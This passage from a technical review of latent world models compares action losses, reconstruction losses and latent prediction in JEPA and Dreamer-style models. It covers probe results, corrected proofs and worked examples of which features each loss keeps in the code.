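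The correlation alone is weak evidence of a loss, because it describes only the distances between codes, and a probe might read information that those distances don't reflect. LeWorldModel's correlation was also close to zero on OGBench-Cube and on Reacher, where a two-joint arm has to reach a target, yet planning succeeded in 66% and 85% of trials, respectively. In the two-ball scenes, planning almost always failed, which makes it more plausible that the code omits the red ball, but a probe would have tested this more directly.

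Qiao and colleagues tested the response to actions directly by restoring a simulator of Two-Room to each of 100 states and running the same 12 action sequences from every state. For each pair of sequences, they compared the distance between the predicted changes in the code with the distance between the physical outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for their own model, AVL. When they picked the sequence with the largest predicted change, its real displacement fell short of the largest available by 15% with LeWorldModel and by 6% with AVL. LeWorldModel's predictions therefore reflected only some of the consequences of actions, although probes read the dot's position almost perfectly in this environment.

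### Recovering the action from two codes

AVL and the repaired model for SLIM both rely on inverse dynamics, the safeguard that Ivashkov and colleagues used in their single-dot experiment.

1. Encode two successive images as h(o) and h(o′).
2. Pass both codes to a small extra network q, which guesses the action that came between them.
3. Compare the guess with the recorded action: ‖q(h(o), h(o′)) − a‖².
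4. Add this action loss to the latent prediction loss, with a weight, and train q and the encoder on it together.
5. Discard q after training, since the planner needs only the encoder and the predictor.

If the code records only the room, q receives the same code twice and can do no better than predict the average action for that room. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that with a completely constant code, the lowest possible loss is the variance of the actions. q can do better only if the two codes differ in a way that depends on the action. For example, codes that record the arm's position in both images reveal whether it moved left. The recorded action is also the kind of outside quantity that Tang and colleagues found missing from latent prediction.

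Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved at random, and the encoder left it out of the code. The dot's position does not help q predict the action, and encoding it would raise the latent prediction loss because its movement is unpredictable. In another experiment, the image showed a triangle that moved and rotated, and the researchers varied which of these changes the agent controlled. They then trained a decoder on the frozen encoder's codes. The decoder produced a sharp triangle when the agent controlled both position and rotation, but a blob averaged over all orientations when the agent did not control rotation.

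In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the extra network only the difference between the codes, h(o′) − h(o), because they worry that a network given both codes could guess the action from cues in the second image without using the change between the images. Using the difference gave 89.1% success on Push-T, against 76.5% with both codes, but the gain on OGBench-Cube was less than a percentage point and well within the variation between runs.

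Delta-JEPA uses an action loss in place of SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. When Zhang and colleagues set the weight of that loss to zero, success on Push-T fell almost to nothing. The drop may be due to collapse, so it doesn't show that the action loss prevents selective loss. In the equivalent run by Ivashkov and colleagues, the codes collapsed only partly. A nonlinear probe on the Push-T codes still explained 43% of the variation in the dot's position, compared with 99% when they used the action loss.

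The SLIM experiments separate the two failures better, because Strohm and colleagues kept SIGReg when they added the action loss. They trained the encoder by applying the action loss to pairs of encoded images. They also applied it to pairs of an encoded image and a predicted code, with a stop-gradient on the encoded image, which trains the predictor but not the encoder.

| Model trained on SLIM | Success (%) | Training runs |
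|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.3 | 3 |
| with action loss on predicted codes only | 1.0 | 1 |
| with action loss on encoded codes only | 29.8 | 3 |
| with both | 34.8 | 3 |
| with both, but actions shuffled among examples | 0.2 | 3 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, no action loss | 4.8 | 1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder, with both | 16.3 | 1 |

The version with shuffled actions had the same extra network and used the same amount of computation, but it gained nothing. Applying the action loss only to predicted codes barely improved the results. Most of the improvement therefore came from the gradient that the loss on the true actions sent into the encoder. With DINOv2 frozen, that gradient could adjust only a small layer after the encoder, and success was less than half as high.

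The repaired model was much better at moving the pusher than at moving objects. It succeeded in 99% of trials when it only had to bring the pusher to a marked zone, but in 24%, 16% and 0% at the three levels that involved pushing objects. A policy that always moved in one direction, chosen with hindsight, succeeded in 20% of trials at the first of those levels. Probes could again read the positions of both the objects and the pusher. The action loss does not strictly require the model to encode object positions, because the action sets only the pusher's movement. Strohm and colleagues present the recovery of these positions as an empirical finding.

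### What actions do not reveal

In Push-T, too, the action can be inferred from the dot alone. The block moves only on contact, so the action loss does less to make the encoder record the block. Probe results from Ivashkov and colleagues are consistent with this. A linear probe explained 99% of the variation in the dot's position from their model's codes and 95% from a SIGReg model's codes. For the block's orientation, it explained 66% from their model's codes and 93% from the SIGReg model's.

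The problem is more serious for objects that the agent can't affect at all. The white ball in the two-ball task carries no information about the action, but the agent still has to avoid it, as a delivery robot has to avoid pedestrians. If such an object moves predictably, the latent prediction loss doesn't penalize encoding it, but the action loss doesn't reward keeping it either. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their method may discard information that a later task needs, and call this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable when every later task concerns what the agent controls, but training can't guarantee that later tasks will be of this kind.

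They also list cases where the recordings are the problem. If two actions have the same visible effect, the extra network can't tell them apart. An encoder that sees one image at a time can't record velocity. If actions in the recordings happen to correlate with something uncontrollable, the encoder may keep information about it because it helps to guess the action.

Planning results are mixed. On OGBench-Cube, Ivashkov and colleagues reached 84% success with the action loss and 59% with SIGReg, while the two were about equal on three simpler tasks. When Qiao and colleagues added the action loss to SIGReg, success rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on Two-Room but fell from 73.2% to 69.1% on OGBench-Cube and from 86.4% to 82.4% on Reacher. The drops are no larger than the variation between evaluation runs, so they show no clear harm, but the results don't show a general benefit either.

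In AVL's second training stage, the current image sometimes contains noise, and the prediction still has to match the code of the clean next image. The action loss stays on, with its extra network frozen, to stop the encoder from discarding the arm along with the noise. This stage raised success on OGBench-Cube to 78.2%. The gains were much larger when Qiao and colleagues disturbed the images during planning. With strong noise, Push-T success was 81.5% for AVL and 15.3% for LeWorldModel. AVL had trained on milder noise, so some of that advantage is unsurprising, but it also scored 62% against LeWorldModel's 14% after a shift in colour saturation that neither model had trained on.

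Push-T may not need an action loss, since Maes and colleagues ended up giving a weight of zero to PLDM's action loss and one other term.

### What probes and decoders find in LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel has neither an action loss nor a reconstruction loss, so its codes show what latent prediction and SIGReg can preserve on their own. Maes and colleagues fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the encoded images and measured how closely the probes' predictions correlated with the true values, including yaw (rotation about the vertical axis).

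| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T: position of the dot | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Push-T: position of the block | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Push-T: angle of the block | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| OGBench-Cube: position of the cube | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| OGBench-Cube: position of the gripper | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| OGBench-Cube: yaw of the gripper | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| OGBench-Cube: yaw of the cube | 0.062 | 0.164 |

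The probes recovered positions almost perfectly but hardly recovered the cube's yaw, with a correlation of 0.062, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation. The task is to put the cube in the right place, so a planner could score well without any record of its yaw. The images do contain at least the gripper's yaw, because a linear probe on DINO-WM's much larger codes recovered it with a correlation of 0.828. For the cube's yaw, the correlation with DINO-WM was only 0.176.

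The probes in *Delta-JEPA* cast doubt on Maes and colleagues' suggestion that compact codes capture fine rotation poorly however they are trained. Zhang and colleagues trained PLDM with its official settings and recovered the cube's yaw with a linear correlation of 0.742, against 0.061 for the PLDM of Maes and colleagues. Their own model reached only 0.241, so an action loss is not enough to preserve yaw. The two sets of results are hard to compare, since Zhang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs instead of 10 and tested their probes on separate trajectories. Even for the cube's position, their probe of LeWorldModel reached a linear correlation of only 0.765. The near-perfect figures for position may therefore depend on how the model was trained and the probe tested.

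Decoded pictures are consistent with the probe results. Maes and colleagues applied their viewing decoder to codes predicted in rollouts. On Push-T, the pictures followed the dot and the block closely. On OGBench-Cube, they preserved the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube, but lost the gripper's orientation in the later predictions.

The codes may also hold little about colour. Maes and colleagues measured the model's prediction error when an object suddenly jumped to a new place or changed colour. A jump raised the error significantly in all three environments, while a colour change had a weaker effect that was not significant. They did not probe the codes for colour, so this evidence is indirect.

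Part of the state can therefore be recovered from a code trained without a reconstruction loss, but how much depends on the recordings. LeWorldModel's codes gave the cube's position to within about a centimetre when the background was plain, but the error was ten centimetres when the same training used recordings with a new photograph behind each episode.

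## What a reconstruction loss guarantees about the latent code

LeWorldModel's latent code could fail to track the cube with little increase in the loss, because neither loss term compares anything with an image. Under a reconstruction loss, a code that misplaces the cube is penalized for wrong pixels both where the cube is and where the decoder draws it. Xing and colleagues base their argument for grounding on such comparisons with images, and support it with two propositions and a theorem. Proposition 1 is correct. Proposition 2 needs conditions that its statement omits, and it rules out less than their argument requires. Theorem 2 is false as stated, but adding one constant corrects it.

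### The case for a loss on observations

Proposition 1 is the familiar collapse result: a constant encoder and a constant predictor bring the latent prediction loss to zero. Proposition 2 concerns the generative loss, ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖. If the data contain at least two different next images, then for a fixed decoder some other encoder and predictor reach a lower loss than the constant pair. Theorem 2 compares the sizes of the two losses:

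latent prediction loss ≤ generative loss + ε

The constant ε is an upper bound on ‖h(g(s)) − s‖, the error from decoding a code s and re-encoding the resulting picture. Xing and colleagues expect ε to be small, which would usually make the latent loss smaller than the generative loss. They infer that the latent loss can miss important mistakes that the generative loss would penalise.

Generative Latent Prediction is a proposed architecture meant to keep agents from planning in pixels. It predicts latent codes at several levels of detail. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, handles fine sensory detail, and a language model handles longer-range structure. A decoder at the lowest level ties the predictions to observations during training.

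In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Majumdar (2026) gives more practical reasons for predicting pixels. Predicting the next frames is an unambiguous task, whereas a model trained to predict whatever is predictable can succeed by producing a constant code. Researchers can score generated video with standard metrics, but a JEPA's loss may not track its later performance. A robot policy that takes camera images as input can run inside a video model, and an experimenter can edit the first frame, for instance by adding an unfamiliar object, to see how the policy responds. Majumdar's main argument is that film-making and social media create commercial demand for better video models whether or not robots need them.

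Most of these advantages come from having a decoder, and a decoder fitted after training would provide some of them. Majumdar also lists failures that training on pixels has not prevented. In the robotics video models of early 2026, objects duplicated, vanished or changed shape, and the models struggled to produce good video longer than 20 to 30 seconds. Majumdar expects video models to dominate robotics for two or three years, but would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component within about five.

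### What Proposition 2 rules out

Xing and colleagues keep the decoder g fixed and take two recorded transitions, (o₁, a₁, o₂) and (o₃, a₃, o₄), whose next images o₂ and o₄ differ. If the code is a constant c, the model predicts the same image g(c) for both transitions, which can match at most one of o₂ and o₄. They then change the encoder and the predictor on these two transitions only, so that the predicted codes decode to exactly o₂ and o₄. This lowers the loss, so the constant code was not optimal.

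This construction needs a decoder that can draw both images. If the decoder instead ignores its input and always draws the average next image, no encoder or predictor can lower the loss. Joint training could in principle stall if the code is also constant. The decoder then always receives c, so its best output under a squared loss is the average image, and no gradient reaches the encoder because the decoder's output does not depend on its input. A constant code can therefore be a point where every gradient is zero, even though it does not minimize the loss when all three networks can change together. Random starting weights make an exact stall unlikely.

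The two transitions also have to differ in their starting image or their action. If the same push from the same image only sometimes topples a block, a deterministic predictor returns one code for both outcomes, and the decoder produces one image.

Even where it applies, the proposition excludes only a code that is the same for every image. A code that records the arm and omits the block can have a much lower generative loss than a constant code, so selective loss is compatible with Proposition 2. The triangle inequality gives a more useful guarantee. Suppose that o₁ and o₃ share a code and that the same action follows each. The model then predicts the same picture x in both cases, and

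‖o₂ − o₄‖ ≤ ‖x − o₂‖ + ‖x − o₄‖

The right-hand side is the sum of the two generative losses, so if two situations with different futures share a code, those losses add up to at least the distance between the futures in pixels. This bound covers selective loss, but the penalty for omitting an object depends on how many pixels it changes, not on how much it matters. An object 10 pixels square fills 0.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so two futures that differ only in its position differ in at most 0.4% of the pixels.

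### Theorem 2 and the scale of the code

Theorem 2 fails in a simple example where each observation is a single number, the encoder is h(o) = 10o and the decoder is g(s) = s/10. Decoding a code and encoding the result returns the same code, so ε is zero. Suppose the next observation is 3 and the predictor returns the code 31. The encoder gives the next observation the code 30, so the latent loss is 1. The decoder turns 31 into 3.1, so the generative loss is 0.1. According to the theorem, the latent loss should be no larger than 0.1.

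The mistake is in the appendix proof, which treats each prediction and each target as the centre of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then half the squared distance between the two centres, so the generative loss of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of 0.005. By the data processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same encoder cannot increase the divergence between them. Xing and colleagues conclude that half the squared distance between the *encoded* centres is also at most 0.005.

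But the encoder in the example multiplies both the distance between the distributions and their spread by ten. Their variance becomes 100, or 101 with the encoder's noise, and the divergence is 1/(2 × 101), or about 0.00495, so the inequality holds. The proof, however, computes the encoded divergence as if the variance were still 1, which would make it 0.5.

To repair the theorem, let L be a limit on how far the encoder stretches distances, so that ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two images. The path from the predicted code to the target code can go through the code of the decoded picture. Writing s for the predicted code f(h(o), a),

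‖s − h(o′)‖ ≤ ‖s − h(g(s))‖ + ‖h(g(s)) − h(o′)‖ ≤ ε + L‖g(s) − o′‖

The latent loss is therefore at most L times the generative loss, plus ε. In the example, L = 10 and the two sides are equal. The bound requires no assumption about Gaussians, and the original theorem is the special case where L is at most 1.

The scale of the code is arbitrary, so the generative loss does not keep L below 1. Which loss is smaller therefore depends on the code's units and does not show which is stricter. The broader claim by Xing and colleagues, that a low latent loss does not guarantee agreement with observations, holds without Theorem 2, because the constant code of Proposition 1 has a latent loss of zero and a large generative loss.

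The term ε measures how much a code changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Xing and colleagues expect it to be small because modern autoencoders are accurate, but autoencoders are trained on the opposite round trip, from image to code and back. Suppose the predictor adds 5 to every correct code and the decoder subtracts 5 before producing the image. Under the generative loss alone, the decoder sees only predicted codes, so the loss can be zero. But ε and the latent loss are both 5, and a second prediction step would start from a code that the encoder would assign to a different image, or to none.

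### From agreement between codes to agreement with images

A bound in the opposite direction is more informative about models that never decode their predictions during training. Let K be a limit on how strongly the decoder magnifies differences, so that ‖g(s) − g(t)‖ ≤ K‖s − t‖ for any two codes. This time the path goes through the decoded picture of the true next code:

‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖ ≤ ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − g(h(o′))‖ + ‖g(h(o′)) − o′‖

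By the definition of K, the first term on the right is at most K times the latent loss. So

generative loss ≤ K × latent prediction loss + reconstruction error at o′

where the reconstruction error is that of the *encoded* next image. If codes agree with codes and encoded images decode well, the predicted codes must decode well too, even if no loss has ever compared a decoded prediction with an image. PlaNet trains on both quantities on the right-hand side, in a probabilistic form.

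The bound holds no matter how the decoder was obtained, so someone could train a JEPA, freeze it, fit a decoder for viewing, and measure both terms on new recordings. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly recommends reconstruction quality as a good way to trace what a code has failed to keep, though it does not consider exact pixels the ultimate goal. However, a JEPA's training does not control the reconstruction term. Codes trained without a decoder provably recover the true state under certain assumptions, but LeWorldModel's codes lost most of the information about the cube when every episode had a new photograph as its background.

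A large K can also make the bound useless. If two images lie 50 units apart, their codes lie 0.01 apart, and the decoder reproduces both images exactly, then K is at least 5,000. A model could then predict the wrong one of the two images with a latent loss of only 0.01. A reported latent loss is hard to interpret without the scale of the code or some estimate of K.

The latent loss also helps guarantee correct predictions over several steps, which the generative loss alone does not. *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics without Reconstructing Microscopic States* (Han, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses a small readout network instead of an image decoder to predict a few summary quantities of a physical system, such as the density of particles in a region. In one example, the quantity is the sum of two signals that decay at different rates, and the code holds its current value and its next value. The predictor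 moves the second number into first place and puts zero in second place. A readout that returns the first number is exactly right about the present and one step ahead, but two steps ahead it always returns zero. For linear systems, Han and colleagues prove that if the readout is exact on encoded states and the latent loss is zero, predictions are correct at every horizon.

### Why adding the two losses still shrinks the code

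The natural next step is to train on the sum of the reconstruction loss, applied to encoded codes, and the squared latent prediction loss. This sum still rewards shrinkage. Choose a number c greater than 1 and change all three networks:

- the encoder divides its output by c;
- the decoder multiplies its input by c before doing what it did before;
- the predictor multiplies its input code by c, predicts as before, and divides the result by c.

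The reconstructions and predicted pictures are unchanged, because the decoder undoes the encoder's scaling. But both codes in the latent loss are c times smaller, so the squared loss falls by a factor of c², just as it does without a decoder. The bound above reflects this, because K grows by a factor of c while the distance between the codes shrinks by the same factor.

Such a code has not collapsed, and uniform shrinkage does not change how the Push-T planner ranks its candidates. But shrinkage harms training, because as c grows, the total loss approaches the reconstruction loss alone, which does not penalize inaccurate predictions. Replacing the latent loss with the generative loss would remove the incentive to shrink the code, since rescaling leaves the generative loss unchanged, but training would then have to decode every prediction.

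Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, ran into this problem in a small linear system whose 20 observed numbers mix a four-number hidden state with distracting noise. After training an autoencoder with a generative loss, they tried to follow the structure of the data more closely by decoding the encoded next observation and comparing predictions with targets in the latent space. The encoder shrank its codes, which lowered the prediction loss without ruining reconstruction. When they added penalties against shrinkage, reconstruction got worse. They took this as a sign that prediction and reconstruction conflict, as advocates of JEPA maintain. They may be right, but they don't specify the penalties or give figures for this experiment, and a badly weighted penalty could have had the same effect.

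In their later model, each number in the code is a weighted sum of the observed numbers. Potapov and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length of each weight vector at 1, so the encoder can choose the vector's direction but cannot shrink it. They call this a restricted solution. It doesn't fix the spread of the codes, so a direction in which the observations barely vary still gives a code close to zero that is easy to predict. They ran into difficulty when they switched off the distracting noise because, as they put it, "zero noise is well-predictable". Dividing each number in the code by its standard deviation across a batch would fix the spread directly, and would also work for a deep encoder.

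Han and colleagues describe the same effect when they train an encoder, a predictor and a readout together, and call it latent scale collapse. They suggest that reconstruction can help because it forces the code to retain information, but by the algebra above, a code can retain everything and still shrink. They address the collapse by alternating between two kinds of update. The first trains the encoder and readout against targets from a frozen copy of the encoder, with the predictor fixed. The second trains the predictor with the encoder fixed. This prevents the target from shrinking together with the prediction within an update.

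A more severe failure occurred in image generation. Researchers usually build a latent diffusion model by training an autoencoder first and then training a diffusion model on its frozen codes. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trained the two together on ImageNet photographs. The effective rank of the codes dropped to nearly 1, and the reconstruction loss hardly fell. Their diffusion model received a mixture tz + (1 − t)n of a code z and random noise n, and had to predict z − n. If every code is zero, the input is only scaled noise and the model can recover the target perfectly, so this loss favors identical codes even though reconstruction requires distinct ones. A stop-gradient on the target code slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. Wang and Zhang also had to make the model predict the clean code, after which the effective rank rose and reconstruction improved.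 Their models do not use actions or predict the future, but they show that a reconstruction loss does not rule out collapse when another loss term favors it strongly enough.

Noise can also protect the code if it enters just before the decoder. A decoder that multiplies a shrunken code by c multiplies the noise by c too. For a linear decoder, suppose that the noise adds A to the squared image error at the original scale, and that the squared latent loss is S. After shrinking by c, these two parts of the total are

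c²A + S/c²

which is smallest when c⁴ = S/A. Shrinking the code further costs more in reconstruction than it saves in prediction.

Another option is a KL term that compares the distribution of a whole batch of codes with a standard Gaussian. *Stochastic and Non-local Closure Modeling for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) trains an autoencoder together with a diffusion model for physical simulations and reports that such a term reliably kept the codes from collapsing. For a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation d, the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian with the same mean is ½(d² − 1 − ln d²), which grows without limit as d approaches zero.

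### Dreamer's training objective

The Dreamer agents also train with a KL term, but theirs compares two distributions for a single image. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested one of these agents, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its code z is random, and the model carries a memory m from step to step that summarises earlier codes and actions. The encoder takes the memory and the current image and returns a distribution q(z | m, o), called the posterior. The predictor takes only the memory and returns a distribution p(z | m), called the prior. The model draws z from the posterior during training and from the prior during imagined rollouts.

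The loss at each time step has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The *prediction loss* L_pred, which contains the reconstruction loss, is the negative log probability of the current image, the reward and whether the episode continues, given z and m. In the image term, the decoder works from a code that the encoder produced, so this term is not the generative loss that Xing and colleagues favour.

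The *dynamics loss* L_dyn and the *representation loss* L_rep both use the divergence KL[q ‖ p], which measures how much the current image changes the model's distribution over the code. L_dyn applies a stop-gradient to the posterior q, so it trains the predictor to match the encoder. L_rep applies the stop-gradient to the prior p instead, so it trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

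The theory behind this sum is a probabilistic counterpart of the bound with K:

−ln p(o | m) ≤ average of −ln p(o | z, m) + KL[q ‖ p]

where the average is over codes drawn from the posterior. The left-hand side measures how improbable the image is under predicted codes, so it is a generative loss. On the right are the reconstruction loss for encoded codes and the gap between encoded and predicted codes. Machine learning researchers know the negative of the right-hand side as the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. There is no K, because rescaling a code changes both distributions in the same way and leaves their KL divergence as it was. Shrinkage therefore gains nothing. The codes in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 consist of categories instead of continuous quantities, so they have no scale to shrink in the first place.

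In practice, the agents depart from this bound. DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*) multiplied the KL term by 0.1 on Atari games. Because this weight is below 1, the total loss no longer bounds the generative loss. DreamerV2 also introduced *KL balancing*, which splits the KL term in two, with a weight of 0.8 for training the predictor and 0.2 for training the encoder. The predictor is poor early in training, and training the encoder equally strongly to match it would damage the codes. DreamerV3 raises the ratio of these weights from 4:1 to 10:1.

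The second modification is *free bits*. DreamerV3 replaces each divergence with

max(1, KL)

in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Below one nat the term is constant and has no gradient, so training concentrates on the prediction loss. Hafner and colleagues added this to avoid a solution in which the codes are trivial to predict but contain too little about the image, which is the danger of collapse in a milder form. They also found that free bits together with a small representation loss removed the need to adjust the settings for each kind of environment. Detailed three-dimensional scenes had needed strong pressure towards simple codes, while games in which single pixels matter had needed weak pressure.

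The floor removes a pressure to discard information, but it does not force the code to hold any. According to *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Dreamer applies its one-nat floor to the sum over the categorical variables in the code. The original method, by Kingma and colleagues, gave each dimension its own floor. With a single shared floor, some variables can carry no information while others account for the full nat.

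Settings that work for one latent code may not suit a larger one. *DreamFormer* (2026), a model for robot manipulation, uses 64 categorical variables where Dreamer uses 32. Summing over twice as many variables strengthened the KL penalty on the encoder and contributed to collapse. The revised schedule first weights the dynamics loss about ten times more heavily than the representation loss, then lowers the ratio to four to one. This lets the encoder fit the images before the predictor constrains it.

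Hafner and colleagues also mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical distribution to limit occasional spikes in the KL terms. With 32 categories, no probability can then fall below 1/3,200, so the divergence for one variable cannot exceed about 8.1 nats.

### Decoders that ignore the code

The collapse in *DreamFormer* and the solution that free bits guard against are related to *posterior collapse*, a failure first studied in variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder returns a distribution over codes, and the VAE's loss adds that distribution's divergence from a fixed prior to the reconstruction loss. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines posterior collapse as the posterior being equal to the prior for every input. The encoder then always returns the same distribution, so a sample from it carries no information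 about the image.

A model can ignore the latent code and still achieve an excellent reconstruction loss if its decoder has another source of information. An autoregressive decoder generates an image one pixel at a time, or a text one word at a time, using everything it has produced so far. During training, it is given the true earlier pixels or words instead. A decoder powerful enough to model the data this way does not need the code, and using it would only add to the KL term. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) points out that ignoring the code is then the global optimum, so better optimisation would not solve the problem.

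*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (2017) separates the loss into a rate R, the KL term, and a distortion D, the reconstruction loss. Suppose the data have an entropy of 100 nats, which is the lowest R + D any model can reach. A sufficiently flexible model can reach it with R = 100 and D = 0, by storing everything in the code, or with R = 0 and D = 100, by storing nothing in the code and leaving the decoder to model the data alone. A low loss on an objective like Dreamer's therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the code contains anything, so the rate has to be reported separately.

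Proposition 2 does not cover this case, because the decoder that Xing and colleagues analyse takes only the code as input. DreamerV2's image decoder is fairly safe for a similar reason. It outputs an average value for each pixel and treats the remaining errors as independent, so it cannot use one pixel to predict the next. It also receives the memory, so the current code may go unused where the memory already predicts the image. That is harmless if earlier codes have put the necessary information into the memory. If all the codes went unused, the memory would contain only past actions, and reconstruction would suffer.

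Some remedies weaken the decoder or delay the KL penalty. The 2018 tutorial lists several, including gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 and randomly hiding earlier words from the decoder. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) restricts the distributions that the encoder and the prior may use so that the two cannot coincide, without changing the decoder or the objective.

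Free bits depend on the decoder as well. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds a random variable to a JEPA and trains it with a KL term, but rejects free bits. In an ordinary VAE, the code affects the output only through the decoder, so any extra information it carries goes towards reconstruction. A JEPA has no decoder to use the allowance this way. Its KL term limits how much information the random variable carries about the target but does not constrain the encoder's output, which could still be constant. The model therefore also keeps a slowly moving target encoder.

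The decoders Majumdar has in mind are much stronger than DreamerV2's. A video model that receives the last few frames can often generate a convincing next frame from those alone, because most of the picture stays the same. If such a model served as the decoder for a latent code, its pictures could look right even if the code contributed little. One way to check is to give the decoder a code from a different episode, keep the earlier frames the same, and measure how much the picture changes.

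## Which features reconstruction and latent prediction favour

A decoder cannot reproduce every detail of an image from 192 numbers, so the training loss determines which features the code keeps. Squared pixel error favours features that account for much of the variation between images. Latent prediction, with a safeguard that fixes the variance of the code, favours features whose next values are predictable. Neither criterion depends on the agent's task.

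### A code with room for one number

Suppose each observation consists of two independent numbers with mean zero. One is the brightness of a flickering screen in the background, with a variance of 9 and no correlation from one time step to the next. The other is the position of an object, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 from one time step to the next. The code is a single number, and the encoder, predictor and decoder are linear.

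If the code keeps the brightness, the decoder restores it exactly and outputs the average position, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the code keeps the position instead, the squared error is 9. A reconstruction loss therefore favours keeping the flickering brightness.

For latent prediction, we fix the variance of the code at 1. A code that holds the brightness, divided by 3, is unpredictable, so the best guess is its average and the error is 1. A code that holds the position has an error of 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10, so latent prediction keeps the object's position. Mixing brightness and position in the code improves neither the reconstruction loss nor the latent prediction loss.

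Which feature reconstruction keeps depends on units. If the screen's contrast falls to a quarter of its original value, the variance of its brightness drops from 9 to about 0.56, and reconstruction keeps the object instead of the screen. Latent prediction is unaffected, because fixing the variance of the code cancels the units.

The generative loss ranks features in a third way, because it rewards keeping a feature of the current image only to the extent that the feature helps generate the next image. Keeping a feature with variance v and step-to-step correlation r lowers the reconstruction loss by v, the generative loss by r²v and the latent prediction loss by r². The table applies these formulas to four features.

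| Feature | Variance | Correlation | Gain in reconstruction | Gain in generative loss | Gain in latent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering screen | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaying curtain | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Object | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fixed background, different in each episode | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The complaint that pixel losses fill the code with noise is therefore strongest against rebuilding the current image. Predicting the next image gives no reason to keep pure flicker, but a large, moderately predictable distraction such as the curtain still outranks the object. The fixed background outranks the object under all three losses, and LeWorldModel did keep static backgrounds of this kind. (The table leaves out actions, which would make whatever the agent moves more predictable.)

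Now suppose that the screen is a signal whose brightness determines which way the robot should push, and the "object" is an irrelevant shadow. The arithmetic is the same, but reconstruction now keeps the feature the robot needs and latent prediction discards it. The generative loss discards it too, because the present signal does not help predict the next one. PlaNet and Dreamer decode codes that the encoder has just produced, so their losses do penalise discarding the signal. The generative loss alone would not, even though it compares every prediction with an observation.

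A larger code does not always make latent prediction keep the flicker. With two numbers, reconstruction keeps both features. A linear encoder trained by latent prediction would also keep both, because the safeguard requires the second number to be uncorrelated with the first, and the flicker is the only other feature a linear encoder can use. A nonlinear encoder can instead fill the second number with the square of the position, shifted and rescaled to have mean zero and variance 1. If the position follows a Gaussian distribution, this number is uncorrelated with the position and has a step-to-step correlation of 0.95², so its prediction error is about 0.19, compared with 1 for the flicker. VICReg's variance and covariance penalties allow this solution, but SIGReg penalises it because the position and its square do not have a joint Gaussian distribution.

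### A visible signal that latent prediction drops

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests the reversed case with small synthetic images. Each 12-by-12-pixel image shows a wave pattern that advances in a fixed way. A 3-by-3-pixel patch in one corner encodes a bit, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action matches that bit. The bit repeats at the next step with probability 0.5, so its current value does not help predict the next one.

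Each training loss was applied to the same encoder architecture, which produced a code of 128 numbers. A linear probe then predicted the bit from the code, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe's accuracy was 100% after reconstruction and 51% after latent prediction with a moving-average target and VICReg-style penalties. Giving the predictor the actions or adding an action loss raised the latter only to 52%. The codes had not collapsed, since their effective rank was between 38 and 42.

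Enlarging the code from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only from 51% to 56%, as one would expect if the encoder fills the extra room with further functions of the predictable background. When Pendharkar added a loss for predicting the reward, accuracy reached 100%. It was 77% with rewards for only 2% of the transitions and 100% with rewards for 5%.

The reward loss was also selective, keeping only the bits that affected the reward, while reconstruction kept all the bits. But the bits were easy to keep through reconstruction here, because the patch fills a sixteenth of the image and the rest follows a simple pattern. Reconstruction could still leave a much smaller signal out of a small code if the background were complicated.

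Unpredictability may not be the whole explanation. In another condition, the agent's actions changed the bit, so a predictor that received the actions could have predicted it. The probe still scored only 51%, probably because a bit missing from the code is also missing from the prediction target. A test that changed only the bit's predictability gives better evidence that unpredictability matters. On a second type of image, the probe scored 61% after latent prediction when the bit was random and 100% when it never changed, although a bit that never changes is an extreme case.

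The action loss failed to preserve the bit because the recorded actions were random. When most of the actions matched the bit, an action loss did preserve it. Braking would similarly depend on the colour of a traffic light in recordings of a competent driver, but not in data from random exploration, which is cheaper to collect.

### What pixel variance leaves until last

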